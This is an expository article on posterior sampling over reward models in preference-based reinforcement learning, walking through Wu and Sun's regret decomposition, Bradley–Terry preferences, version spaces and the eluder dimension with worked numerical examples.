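# Posterior sampling over reward models in preference-based reinforcement learning

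## Rewards, preferences, regret and posterior sampling

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a learner is trained to act using comparisons, in which a person looks at two examples of its behaviour and reports which is better. The learner doesn't receive the numerical reward that the environment returns after each action in ordinary reinforcement learning. It assumes that the person's choices reflect some reward function, and it has to estimate that function from the choices while still acting reasonably well. Posterior sampling over reward models is one way to do both. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the reward functions that could be the true one, draws one at random before each round, and acts as though it were correct.

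Wu and Sun (2024), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, proved bounds on how much such a learner loses in reward while it learns. The setting and notation below follow theirs.

### Hidden rewards and the preference model

In each state, the learner picks an action, and a transition rule, usually with some randomness, determines the next state. Each episode lasts $H$ steps and begins from the same starting state. A policy is a rule for picking actions. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions. For a language model answering one prompt, the trajectory is the response.

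The true reward $r^*$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every action in every state. The reward of a whole trajectory, $r^*(\tau)$, is the sum over its $H$ steps, so it lies between 0 and $H$. The learner sees neither the steps' rewards nor the sum. In round $t$ it chooses two policies, $\pi^0_t$ and $\pi^1_t$, and runs each for one episode to get the trajectories $\tau^0_t$ and $\tau^1_t$. It may then query the person, asking which trajectory is better. Human answers are expensive, so Wu and Sun let the learner skip the query in some rounds and count queries separately from losses.

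A link function $\Phi$ connects the hidden reward to the answer:

$$\Pr(\tau^1 \text{ preferred to } \tau^0) = \Phi\big(r^*(\tau^1) - r^*(\tau^0)\big).$$

$\Phi$ increases with the difference in reward, and $\Phi(x) + \Phi(-x) = 1$ because exactly one of the two trajectories wins. The usual choice is the logistic function $\Phi(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which gives the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons from 1952. With this choice, two trajectories of equal reward each win half the time. A trajectory whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins about 88%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

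*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this model to train neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots. Raters compared clips one to two seconds long rather than whole episodes. The paper also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, since people make some mistakes even when the comparison is obvious. This caps the winning probability at 95%, but the curve still rises with the difference and is still symmetric, so it is also a link function in Wu and Sun's sense. The plain logistic version remains the default. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) presents it as part of the standard framework, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) uses the same formula with responses in place of trajectories.

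Wu and Sun also require the slope of $\Phi$ to be at least some positive number $1/\kappa$ over the range of possible reward differences, from $-H$ to $H$. Where the curve is almost flat, a large difference and a very large one produce nearly the same answers, so the comparisons carry little information about which it was. The regret bounds depend on $\kappa$. For the logistic link, $\kappa = 2 + e^{H} + e^{-H}$, which is about 22,000 for ten-step episodes but only about 5 if trajectory rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

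Only the difference in reward appears in the formula, and this limits what preferences can ever reveal. Add a constant $c$ to the reward of every trajectory and it cancels:

$$\Phi\big((r^*(\tau^1)+c) - (r^*(\tau^0)+c)\big) = \Phi\big(r^*(\tau^1) - r^*(\tau^0)\big).$$

Adding a constant to the reward changes no preference probability, so queries cannot determine the reward's overall level. This does not affect the choice of policy, since the constant changes every policy's value by the same amount. Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to have mean zero.

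Preferences leave the rewards of single steps undetermined in another way. If every episode spends its first step in one room and its second in another, adding 0.2 to the reward of every action in the first room and subtracting 0.2 from the reward of every action in the second leaves all trajectory totals, and hence all preferences, unchanged. For this reason, Wu and Sun measure the difficulty of learning a class of reward functions by the reward differences its functions assign to pairs of trajectories, and do not claim that the learned reward is accurate at each step. The scale of the reward does affect the preference probabilities once $\Phi$ is fixed. For example, doubling every reward turns a 73% preference into an 88% one.

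### Regret over a pair of policies

The value $V(\pi)$ of a policy is its average trajectory reward under $r^*$, and $V^*$ is the value of the best policy. The regret of round $t$ is

$$2V^* - V(\pi^0_t) - V(\pi^1_t).$$

If the best policy has value 8 and the learner runs policies with values 7 and 5, the round's regret is (8 − 7) + (8 − 5) = 4. Both policies count because the learner runs both, and the regret accrues whether or not it makes a query. Zero regret therefore requires both policies to be optimal. But a learner that runs the same policy twice may get two nearly identical trajectories, and it learns almost nothing from comparing them. This is a form of the trade-off that *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes between exploiting what one knows and gathering information that may improve later results.

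Cumulative regret is the total regret over $T$ rounds. It is at most $2HT$, so a bound is informative only if it is smaller than that, and the main question is how the bound grows with $T$. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, a hundred times as many rounds produce only ten times the regret, and the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

There are two ways to state such a bound. Worst-case regret, also called frequentist regret, treats the true reward as fixed but unknown. The bound has to hold for every reward function in the class, including whichever one suits the learner least. Bayesian regret treats the true reward as a random draw from a known distribution, the prior, and averages:

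$$\text{BayesRegret}_T = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(2V^* - V(\pi^0_t) - V(\pi^1_t)\big)\right].$$

The expectation runs over true rewards drawn from the prior, and also over the chance in the transitions, the person's answers and the learner's own randomisation. (Wu and Sun put a prior on the transition rule as well.)

Bayesian regret is an average over the prior, so it can be far lower than the regret for some reward functions. Suppose a learner's regret is 10 for 99% of the reward functions, weighted by the prior, and 100,000 for the remaining 1%. Its Bayesian regret is about 1,010, but its worst-case regret is 100,000, and that is the regret it incurs for a person whose preferences fall in that 1%.

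Osband and Van Roy (2017) note in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* that a regret bound that holds for every member of a class gives the same bound on Bayesian regret for any prior on that class, but that the converse holds only partially. Regret is never negative, so if the Bayesian regret is at most $B$ and some reward function has prior probability $p$, the expected regret under that function is at most $B/p$. If $p$ is 1%, this guarantee is a hundred times weaker than the Bayesian one. Under a continuous prior, every single function has probability zero, so the argument covers only sets of functions with positive prior probability.

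Still, a Bayesian bound limits how often regret can be far above its average. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) shows this with Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds twenty times its mean at most 5% of the time. If the Bayesian regret is 1,000, then over draws from the prior, the regret exceeds 20,000 with probability at most 5%. The paper also describes a case where average and worst-case regret are equal. The reward is linear, its coefficient vector is uniformly distributed on a sphere, and the set of available actions is unchanged by rotation, so every true reward is equally hard. A later discussion covers how well such bounds hold when the prior is wrong.

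### From a prior to a posterior

The history at round $t$, written $\mathcal{H}_t$, is everything observed before that round: the past pairs of trajectories, the answers to past queries, and the learner's own past random draws. The likelihood of a candidate reward function $r$ is the probability that a person with reward $r$ would have given the recorded answers. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The result is the posterior, the distribution of the true reward given the history. Write $\tau_i^+$ for the trajectory that the person preferred in round $i$ and $\tau_i^-$ for the other, and let $\rho$ be the prior. Then

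$$\rho_t(r) \;\propto\; \rho(r) \prod_{i<t,\ \text{queried}} \Phi\big(r(\tau_i^+) - r(\tau_i^-)\big).$$

Rounds without a query contribute no factor, and neither do the learner's past draws. Each draw depended only on the data available at the time and on fresh randomness independent of $r^*$, so its probability is the same under every candidate and cancels in the rescaling.

Suppose, for example, that only two reward functions, A and B, are possible, with prior probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and that the link function is logistic. A and B differ on two trajectories. The learner queries that pair, and the person prefers $\tau^1$.

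| Hypothesis | Prior | Reward of $\tau^1$ | Reward of $\tau^0$ | Likelihood of the answer | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 2 | 1 | $\Phi(1) = 0.731$ | 0.219 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.70 | 1 | 3 | $\Phi(-2) = 0.119$ | 0.083 | 0.28 |

One answer raises the probability of A from 30% to 72%. B remains possible because a person with reward B would still prefer $\tau^1$ about one time in eight.

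A third hypothesis, C, equals B plus one point on every trajectory. Every possible answer has the same likelihood under C as under B, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities always equals the prior ratio. The same policies are optimal under both, and each policy has the same regret under both, so failing to tell them apart does not increase regret.

### Posterior sampling with numerical rewards

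Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, is easiest to explain when the learner observes numerical rewards and runs one policy per episode. Before each episode, the learner samples one complete model of the environment from the posterior given the history, computes the optimal policy for that model, and follows it until the episode ends. It then updates the posterior with what it observed. In the simplest case, with a few independent actions and no states, the learner samples a mean reward for each action and takes the action with the highest sampled mean.

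Under posterior sampling, the learner picks each policy with the probability that it is optimal given the evidence so far. It occasionally tries a policy that looks mediocre but whose value is uncertain, and almost never tries one that the evidence has nearly ruled out. The main alternative, optimism, builds a set of statistically plausible models and acts on the most favourable one. Building and searching this set can be intractable. Posterior sampling solves only one model per episode, but it needs a prior and a way to sample from the posterior.

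Posterior sampling goes back to Thompson's *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* (1933). Thompson wanted even a little data to guide actions that could not wait for more. Strens applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2000 as a heuristic, and Osband, Van Roy and Russo proved a regret bound in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013).

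With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $N$ total time steps, that bound on the Bayesian regret is of order $HS\sqrt{AN\log(SAN)}$ for any prior. Osband and colleagues also compared posterior sampling in simulations with UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm with a similar guarantee. They tested both on RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which swimming with the current always works and earns a small reward, while swimming against it often fails but leads to a much larger one. Over 10,000 steps of the episodic version, posterior sampling accumulated a regret of about 69 and UCRL2 about 1,260. On randomly generated environments, UCRL2's regret was closer to six times that of posterior sampling. RiverSwim is the better evidence because the random environments were drawn from the prior that posterior sampling used, which is the most favourable case for it.

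The analysis rests on one identity. Let $r_t$ be the posterior draw in round $t$. Given the history, $r_t$ and the true reward $r^*$ have the same distribution, so for any function $g$ that the history determines,

$$\mathbb{E}[g(r_t) \mid \mathcal{H}_t] = \mathbb{E}[g(r^*) \mid \mathcal{H}_t].$$

Russo and Van Roy use this property for actions: given the history, the action the learner selects and the optimal action have the same distribution. Osband and colleagues state it for whole models of the environment. The property follows almost directly from the definition of the posterior as the distribution of $r^*$ given the history. The learner draws $r_t$ from exactly that distribution, provided that its prior is the distribution $r^*$ was drawn from and its posterior is exact.

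Having the same distribution is much weaker than being equal. In the example above, the draw is A with probability 0.72 and the truth is A with probability 0.72, but the two are independent given the history and agree only about 60% of the time. What the identity does is to replace an unknown quantity by a known one. Regret involves the value of the best policy under $r^*$, which the learner cannot compute. The value of the best policy under $r_t$ has the same expectation, and the learner has just computed it. Write $V_r(\pi)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, and let $\pi_t$ be the optimal policy for $r_t$. With the transition rule known, for simplicity, the expected regret of one episode becomes

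$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^* - V_{r^*}(\pi_t) \mid \mathcal{H}_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[V_{r_t}(\pi_t) - V_{r^*}(\pi_t) \mid \mathcal{H}_t\big].$$

The right-hand side compares the same policy under two reward functions. The learner runs this policy, so the data it generates give direct information about the difference between the two values. The substitution applies only to the first term. In $V_{r^*}(\pi_t)$, the policy depends on the draw, so the history does not fix this value as a function of $r^*$. Replacing $r^*$ with $r_t$ there as well would wrongly make the regret zero.

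The equality also holds only on average. Suppose the learner must choose between the two trajectories in the table. If the truth is A and the draw is B, it picks $\tau^0$ and loses 1, while the right-hand side is $3 - 1 = 2$. If the truth is B and the draw is A, the loss is 2 and the right-hand side is 1. Each mismatch has probability 0.20, so both sides average 0.60.

With numerical rewards, this is enough to start bounding regret, because observations determine the level of $V_{r^*}(\pi_t)$. Preferences don't determine that level, so Wu and Sun's version has to include the second policy of each round.

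## How a posterior draw stands in for the true reward

Wu and Sun call their version of posterior sampling for preferences Preference-based Thompson Sampling (PbTS). Its regret proof begins with an identity that turns regret, which depends on an unknown best policy, into two errors that data can reduce. The first is the error in the drawn transition rule, and the second is the error in the drawn reward's estimate of how much better one of the round's two policies is than the other.

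### The algorithm

The learner starts with a prior on reward functions, a prior on transition rules and an arbitrary policy $\pi^0_0$. In each round $t$ from 1 to $T$, it takes these steps:

1. It computes the posterior on the true reward from the answers to past queries, using the formula in the previous section.
2. It computes the posterior on the true transition rule $P^*$. The posterior probability of a candidate rule $P$ is proportional to its prior probability times the probability, under $P$, of the state changes in past trajectories.
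3. It draws a reward function $r_t$ and a transition rule $P_t$ from these posteriors.
4. It computes the policy $\pi^0_t$ that is optimal for $r_t$ and $P_t$.
5. It takes the previous round's policy, $\pi^0_{t-1}$, as the comparator $\pi^1_t$.
6. It runs both policies for one episode each, and queries the person only if reward functions from the posterior disagree enough about the two trajectories.

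PbTS is appealing largely because step 4 is an ordinary planning problem. The learner already has a complete reward function and transition rule, so it can find the best policy with standard dynamic programming. Earlier algorithms with regret bounds for preference feedback kept a set of plausible policies and searched it for an informative pair. Wu and Sun describe that search as intractable even when the states and actions are few enough to list in a table.

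Russo and Van Roy give an example of the same advantage with numerical rewards, in which the actions are the points of a polytope (a region with flat sides) and the reward is linear. A learner that samples a reward function only has to solve a linear program, which is easy. A standard optimistic learner has to maximise a curved upper bound on the reward over the same region, which is NP-hard.

Wu and Sun identify computing the posteriors as the bottleneck in PbTS. The learner needs only samples from them, so it can use approximate samplers, though the proof assumes exact draws. PbTS also works unchanged if the reward is assigned to the whole trajectory rather than summed over steps, but nobody knows how to plan efficiently in general in that case.

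### Replacing the optimal value

Each round's comparator is the previous round's policy, so the comparators' regrets are those of the current policies, one round late. It is therefore enough to bound the regret of $\pi^0_t$, the current policy, and double it:

$$\text{BayesRegret}_T \le H + 2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[V^* - V_{r^*,P^*}(\pi^0_t)\big].$$

Here $V_{r,P}(\pi)$ is the average trajectory reward of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$ and transition rule $P$. The extra $H$ accounts for the arbitrary starting policy, which is not optimal for any posterior draw. Wu and Sun instead start their sum at round 0 and treat that policy like the rest. The difference is at most a constant and does not affect how the bound grows with $T$.

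The proof then makes the substitution from the end of the previous section, with an unknown transition rule added. Given the history $\mathcal{H}_t$, the pair $(r_t, P_t)$ has the same distribution as the pair $(r^*, P^*)$, so the optimal value under the draw can stand in for $V^*$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^* - V_{r^*,P^*}(\pi^0_t) \mid \mathcal{H}_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[V_{r_t,P_t}(\pi^0_t) - V_{r^*,P^*}(\pi^0_t) \mid \mathcal{H}_t\big].$$

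The argument requires $P_t$ to be drawn from the posterior given the same history that the expectation conditions on. Wu and Sun's pseudocode departs from this slightly. Its transition posterior multiplies only over the trajectories of the current policies and omits those of the comparators, while the history in the proof contains both. The learner therefore ignores half of its transitions and does not draw from the posterior given everything it has seen. Including the comparators' trajectories in the product fixes this and requires no new data, because the learner has already observed them. The problem does not arise for a language model answering one prompt, because each new token is appended to the text and the transition rule is therefore known exactly.

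### Replacing the comparator's value

The right-hand side still compares a drawn value with a true value of the same policy, and preferences do not fix the level of either reward function. The proof therefore brings in the comparator. It adds and subtracts two quantities: the current policy's value under the drawn reward and true transition rule, $V_{r_t,P^*}(\pi^0_t)$, and the comparator's true value, $V_{r^*,P^*}(\pi^1_t)$. This gives

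$$\begin{aligned}
V_{r_t,P_t}(\pi^0_t) - V_{r^*,P^*}(\pi^0_t) ={}& \big[V_{r_t,P_t}(\pi^0_t) - V_{r_t,P^*}(\pi^0_t)\big] \\
&+ \big[V_{r_t,P^*}(\pi^0_t) - V_{r^*,P^*}(\pi^1_t)\big] \\
&+ \big[V_{r^*,P^*}(\pi^1_t) - V_{r^*,P^*}(\pi^0_t)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

So far this is only algebra, and it holds for every outcome. The bracket on the second line is awkward, because it compares the current policy's drawn reward with the comparator's true reward. The proof fixes this by swapping the truth for the draw once more:

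$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_{r^*,P^*}(\pi^1_t) \mid \mathcal{H}_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[V_{r_t,P^*}(\pi^1_t) \mid \mathcal{H}_t\big].$$

The swap works because the learner chose the comparator $\pi^1_t$ before drawing $r_t$. Given the history, $\pi^1_t$ is fixed, so its value is the same function of the reward for both $r_t$ and the true reward. The swap doesn't work for the current policy's true value, because $\pi^0_t$ depends on $r_t$.

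Making the swap and regrouping gives Wu and Sun's decomposition:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^* - V_{r^*,P^*}(\pi^0_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{V_{r_t,P_t}(\pi^0_t) - V_{r_t,P^*}(\pi^0_t)}_{\text{dynamics error}}\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\big(V_{r_t,P^*}(\pi^0_t) - V_{r_t,P^*}(\pi^1_t)\big) - \big(V_{r^*,P^*}(\pi^0_t) - V_{r^*,P^*}(\pi^1_t)\big)}_{\text{reward error}}\Big].$$

The decomposition is an equality, so it adds no slack to the bound. It holds for any link function and any class of reward functions, including those represented by neural networks. It also holds in every round, including the first, when the draw comes from the prior. The learner needs no confidence set or uncertainty bonus. Wu and Sun's main text omits the factor of 2 that their appendix puts in front of the two sums, but this doesn't affect their final bound, which hides constant factors.

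Swapping the comparator's value relies on two further assumptions. The first is that the history determines the comparator policy. For this part of the proof, Wu and Sun include only trajectories and answers in the history. These may not be enough to identify the policy that produced them, because that policy depended on a random draw. Adding the learner's past draws to the history solves this and, as explained in the previous section, leaves the posterior unchanged.

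The other assumption is that the true reward and the true transition rule are independent under the prior. The swap keeps $P^*$ and changes only the reward, so $r^*$ must not carry information about $P^*$ that $r_t$ lacks. Suppose the comparator always opens the same door, which leads to the left or right room with equal posterior probability, and a reward of 1 always lies in whichever room the door leads to. The comparator's true value is then always 1. But a drawn reward function puts the 1 in the correct room only half the time, so the comparator's average value under the draw is 0.5.

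With a correlated prior, a learner would have to draw $r_t$ and $P_t$ jointly, and the proof would have to swap them together, replacing $V_{r^*,P^*}(\pi^1_t)$ by $V_{r_t,P_t}(\pi^1_t)$. The decomposition would then also contain a dynamics error for the comparator. Correlation does not seem to be a fundamental obstacle to posterior sampling, at least in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that exact posterior sampling achieves the best possible leading rate of regret in that setting, even when the prior correlates every part of the reward and the transition rule. Osband and Van Roy had conjectured that posterior sampling was optimal under more restrictive priors. The proof does not imply the same result for preference feedback, but it is good evidence that acting on a single draw does not in itself waste data.

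### What the two errors measure

The dynamics error is the difference in one policy's value between two environments under the same reward function. Adding a constant to the drawn reward of every trajectory changes both values equally, so the unknown level of the reward cancels. The remaining difference depends on how well $P_t$ predicts the next state, and the learner observes next states in every episode, with or without a query.

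Wu and Sun bound the dynamics error with a standard result called the simulation lemma. The error is at most $H$ times the expected sum, along the trajectory, of the total variation distances between the next-state distributions under $P_t$ and $P^*$. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. In a ten-step episode with a distance of 0.01 at every step, the error is at most 10 × 10 × 0.01 = 1, out of a maximum reward of 10.

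The reward error compares two reward functions in one environment, the real one. Every term in it uses $P^*$, so one can write it as an average over the trajectories the learner actually generates:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_t(\tau^0_t) - r_t(\tau^1_t)\big) - \big(r^*(\tau^0_t) - r^*(\tau^1_t)\big)\Big].$$

The link function converts the reward difference $r^*(\tau^0_t) - r^*(\tau^1_t)$ into a probability of preference. If the person answers a query about these trajectories, the answer is evidence about that difference. The next section shows how the answers keep the total reward error small.

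### Why the proof subtracts the comparator

The equation was already correct without the comparator. But the proof cannot track the signs of the errors in a general class of reward functions, so it has to bound their absolute values and show that these shrink as data accumulate, which may never happen without the comparator.

Suppose that two reward functions each have posterior probability 1/2, and that one gives every trajectory 0.5 more than the other. As with hypotheses B and C in the previous section, no query can distinguish them, and a learner that follows their shared optimal policy has no regret. With the transition rule known, the difference $V_{r_t}(\pi^0_t) - V_{r^*}(\pi^0_t)$ is 0.5 a quarter of the time, −0.5 a quarter of the time and zero otherwise. Its average is zero, which is the correct regret, but its absolute value averages 0.25 in every round, no matter how many queries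 the person answers. After 10,000 rounds, a bound that adds up these absolute values is 2,500, even though the learner's regret is zero.

Subtracting the comparator removes the problem because both reward functions assign the same difference to any pair of policies. The reward error is therefore zero whichever function is true and whichever one the learner draws. The subtraction also cancels errors in how the learned reward divides a trajectory's total among its steps, which preferences cannot correct either.

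Analyses with numerical rewards have a freer choice of what to insert. Russo and Van Roy use an upper confidence bound $U_t(a)$, the highest plausible mean reward of action $a$ given the history. Let $A^*$ be the optimal action, $A_t$ the action the learner samples and $f$ the true mean reward. The matching distributions of $A^*$ and $A_t$ give $U_t(A^*)$ and $U_t(A_t)$ the same average, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(A^*) - f(A_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[U_t(A_t) - f(A_t)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[f(A^*) - U_t(A^*)\big].$$

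The last term is usually negative, because $U_t$ is rarely below the true reward. The term before it shrinks as the learner observes rewards and $U_t(A_t)$ approaches $f(A_t)$. The equation holds for every choice of $U_t$, so the learner benefits from the tightest confidence bounds anyone can construct, without computing any. But $U_t$ bounds the reward of a single action, and preference feedback leaves the level of that reward uncertain, so the gap between $U_t$ and $f$ need not close. Wu and Sun replace the confidence bound with the value of a policy, so that each reward function is evaluated on both policies and its level cancels.

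### A check with two hypotheses

The identity is easiest to check when an episode is a single choice between two options, A and B, so there is no dynamics error. Under hypothesis 1, A has reward 1 and B has reward 0. Under hypothesis 2, the rewards are swapped. The posterior gives hypothesis 1 probability 0.7 and hypothesis 2 probability 0.3, and the comparator plays A.

The true reward and the posterior draw are independent given the history, so the probability of each combination is the product of their probabilities. The table lists the regret of the current policy.

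| Truth | Draw | Probability | Current policy plays | Regret | Current minus comparator, drawn reward | Current minus comparator, true reward | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.49 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.21 | B | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.21 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.09 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average regret is 0.21 × 1 + 0.21 × 1 = 0.42. The average reward error is 0.21 × 2 = 0.42 as well.

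As in the earlier example, the learner's loss and the reward error agree only on average. Whenever truth and draw differ, the learner loses 1, but the reward error is 2 in one case and 0 in the other. The error averages 1 over these cases because they are equally likely, each with probability 0.7 × 0.3. Drawing from the posterior provides this symmetry between truth and draw. A later section repeats the example with a wrong prior.

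The regret of 0.42 excludes the comparator. Playing A adds 0.3 on average, which the proof already includes as the previous round's regret.

The example also shows how a draw that causes regret in one round can make up for it by reducing regret in later rounds. When the draw is hypothesis 2, the learner runs B against A and can ask a person which is better. With a logistic link, the person gives the answer that fits the true hypothesis 73% of the time. If the person prefers A, the probability of hypothesis 1 rises from 0.70 to 0.86, and the current policy's expected regret in the next round falls from 0.42 to 0.24. If the person prefers B, the probability drops to 0.46 and the expected regret rises to 0.50. Averaged over both answers, the expected regret falls to 0.34.

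### Using the maximum-likelihood estimate instead

A simpler learner would skip the random draw and act on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the reward function under which the recorded answers are most probable. This is close to the common practice of fitting one reward model to the preferences and then optimising a policy against it. The decomposition fails for such a learner because neither swap is valid. Given the history, the estimate is a single fixed function while the true reward is still uncertain, so a quantity computed from the estimate need not equal the average of that quantity over the posterior.

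In the example, the optimal value is 1 under both hypotheses, so the estimate happens to get it right. Now suppose that B is worth only 0.5 under hypothesis 2, and that hypothesis 2 is the estimate, with posterior probability 0.7. The best option is then worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 on average, but only 0.5 under the estimate. A proof that used the estimate's optimal value in place of the true one would understate the regret by 0.15. Overestimating the optimal value would keep the bound valid, and optimistic algorithms do so on purpose, but a maximum-likelihood estimate can be too high or too low.

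In the original example, the estimate overstates the comparator's value. If the two hypotheses have equal prior probability, a posterior of 0.7 makes hypothesis 1 the estimate. The comparator plays A, which is worth 1 under the estimate but only 0.7 on average under the posterior. The current policy also plays A, so the reward error is zero, but the expected regret is 0.3.

This learner's expected regret for one round is 0.3, which is lower than the 0.42 of posterior sampling. But it compares A with A, and the person is equally likely to pick either one under both hypotheses, so the estimate never changes and the learner never tries B. After 1,000 rounds, the current policies have an expected total regret of 300, and the reward error is still zero. Proofs for learners that start from a maximum-likelihood estimate rely on another source of exploration, such as the random noise that Wu and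 Sun add to the estimate in their algorithm for linear rewards.

The posterior mean, the average of all reward functions weighted by their posterior probabilities, gets only one of the two values right. In the original example it assigns 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B. The comparator's value under the mean is 0.7, which is the correct average because a policy's value is linear in the reward. But the best option under the mean is also worth only 0.7, while the best option under the true reward is always worth 1. Averaging the reward functions before choosing the best option loses the information that B might be better. A posterior draw keeps that possibility and leads the learner to play B 30% of the time.

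## How disagreement between two posterior draws bounds regret

The reward error is how much the learner's draw $r_t$ and the true reward $r^*$ disagree about the difference in reward between the round's two trajectories. Given the history, $r_t$ and $r^*$ are independent draws from the posterior. Wu and Sun prove that the total disagreement over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors (Lemma C.5). The same lemma covers the dynamics error, with next-state distributions in place of reward differences.

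### A single reward difference

Suppose the learner compares the same two trajectories in every round, and the only unknown is the difference between their rewards. The prior on this difference is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. To keep the formulas simple, suppose the learner observes not a preference but the difference itself plus normal noise of variance 1 in each round. After $n$ observations, the posterior is normal with variance $\sigma^2 = 1/(n+1)$. The gap between two independent draws from it is normal with mean 0 and variance $2\sigma^2$, so its average absolute value is $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$.

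| Observations | Posterior standard deviation $\sigma$ | Expected disagreement between two draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

The truth has the same distribution as a draw, so these figures are also the average error of the learner's draw. They add up to about 21 over the first 100 rounds and about 224 over the first 10,000. The total error therefore grows about elevenfold when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold, which is close to $\sqrt{T}$ growth.

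This case is easy because every observation concerns the pair the learner will face next. In general, a round can produce two trajectories the learner has never seen, and the posterior has no simple formula. The proof therefore works with a set of plausible reward functions and uses the posterior only to show that the draws almost always fall in that set.

### The version space

Write $x_i$ for the pair of trajectories in round $i$, and $p_r(x_i)$ for the probability, under reward function $r$, that the person prefers the first of them. Let $\hat r_t$ be the maximum-likelihood estimate from the queries before round $t$. The version space contains the reward functions whose predictions on those queries are close to the estimate's:

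$$\mathcal{V}_t = \Big\{ r : \sum_{i<t,\ \text{queried}} \big(p_r(x_i) - p_{\hat r_t}(x_i)\big)^2 \le b \Big\}.$$

Wu and Sun show that if $b = 98\log(2N/\delta)$, the true reward lies in $\mathcal{V}_t$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, even though the learner chooses its trajectories based on earlier answers. The bracketing number $N$ measures the size of the class by the number of narrow brackets needed to cover it. A bracket is a pair of functions, one below the other, that covers every function between them. For a finite class, $N$ is at most the number of functions.

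This is because a reward function that predicts poorly on many queries assigns the recorded answers a much lower probability than the true reward function does. The probability that it fits them better than the true function by chance falls exponentially with the sum of its squared errors. The proof has to rule out such chance fits for every function in the class at once, so $b$ grows with the logarithm of $N$.

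The limit $b$ applies to the sum of the squared differences, however many queries the learner has made, so the average squared difference shrinks with more queries. With 1,000 candidate functions and $\delta = 1/10{,}000$, $b$ is about 1,650. After a million queries, the predictions of any function in the version space differ from the estimate's by at most about 0.04 in root mean square. After 10,000 queries, they can differ by up to 0.41, so the limit is nearly useless. During the first 1,650 queries, the version space excludes no candidates, because no squared difference can exceed 1. The constant 98 makes the bound very cautious but doesn't affect how it grows with $T$.

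### From the truth to the draws

Nothing so far has involved a prior. The statement about the version space holds for each fixed true reward, so it also holds on average over true rewards drawn from the prior. The history determines $\mathcal{V}_t$, and given the history, the draw and the truth have the same distribution. Hence

$$\Pr(r_t \notin \mathcal{V}_t \mid \mathcal{H}_t) = \Pr(r^* \notin \mathcal{V}_t \mid \mathcal{H}_t).$$

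Averaged over histories, the right-hand side is at most $\delta$, so the left-hand side is too. The probability that at least one function lies outside the set is therefore at most $2\delta$. In that case they disagree by at most $2H$, because each reward difference lies between $-H$ and $H$. Over $T$ rounds, these failures add at most $4HT\delta$ to the total disagreement, which is 4 for any $T$ when $\delta = 1/(HT)$.

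The guarantee that the draw lies in the version space with high probability holds only on average over histories. After an unlucky run of answers, the posterior may put most of its weight outside the version space, but such runs are rare under the prior. If the learner drew from some other distribution, the truth would still lie in the version space with high probability, but the draw might regularly fall outside it.

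The learner never computes the version space or the maximum-likelihood estimate. Both appear only in the proof, like the upper confidence bounds in Russo and Van Roy's analysis.

### Disagreement inside the version space

When both functions lie in $\mathcal{V}_t$, the proof bounds their disagreement on the new pair by the largest disagreement between any two members of the set. This bound is loose. In the normal example, an interval that contains the truth with probability 99.99% is about $7.8\sigma$ wide, while two draws disagree by $1.13\sigma$ on average.

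In return, the proof does not need to account for how the learner chose its trajectories. The draw determines the current policy, which generates one of the two trajectories. Given that trajectory, the draw is no longer a typical sample from the posterior, because it tends to overestimate the reward of its own policy's behavior. The largest disagreement is taken over every function in the set, so it covers a draw with this bias.

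The remaining problem is to limit how often reward functions that agree on past pairs can disagree on a new one. Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension for this purpose. A new pair depends on a group of earlier pairs at scale $\omega$ if any two reward functions whose disagreements on the group add up to at most $\omega$ also disagree by at most $\omega$ on the new pair. The eluder dimension at scale $\omega$ is the length of the longest sequence of pairs in which, for some single scale $\omega' \geq \omega$, no pair depends on its predecessors at scale $\omega'$.

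For example, take three responses to one prompt, A, B and C. The reward difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. If two reward functions nearly agree on A and B and on B and C, they also nearly agree on A and C, so the pair (A, C) depends on the other two pairs. Similarly, a pair among $n$ responses depends on earlier pairs whenever a chain of them links its two responses. The dimension is therefore at most $n-1$. A hundred responses form 4,950 pairs, but the dimension is at most 99.

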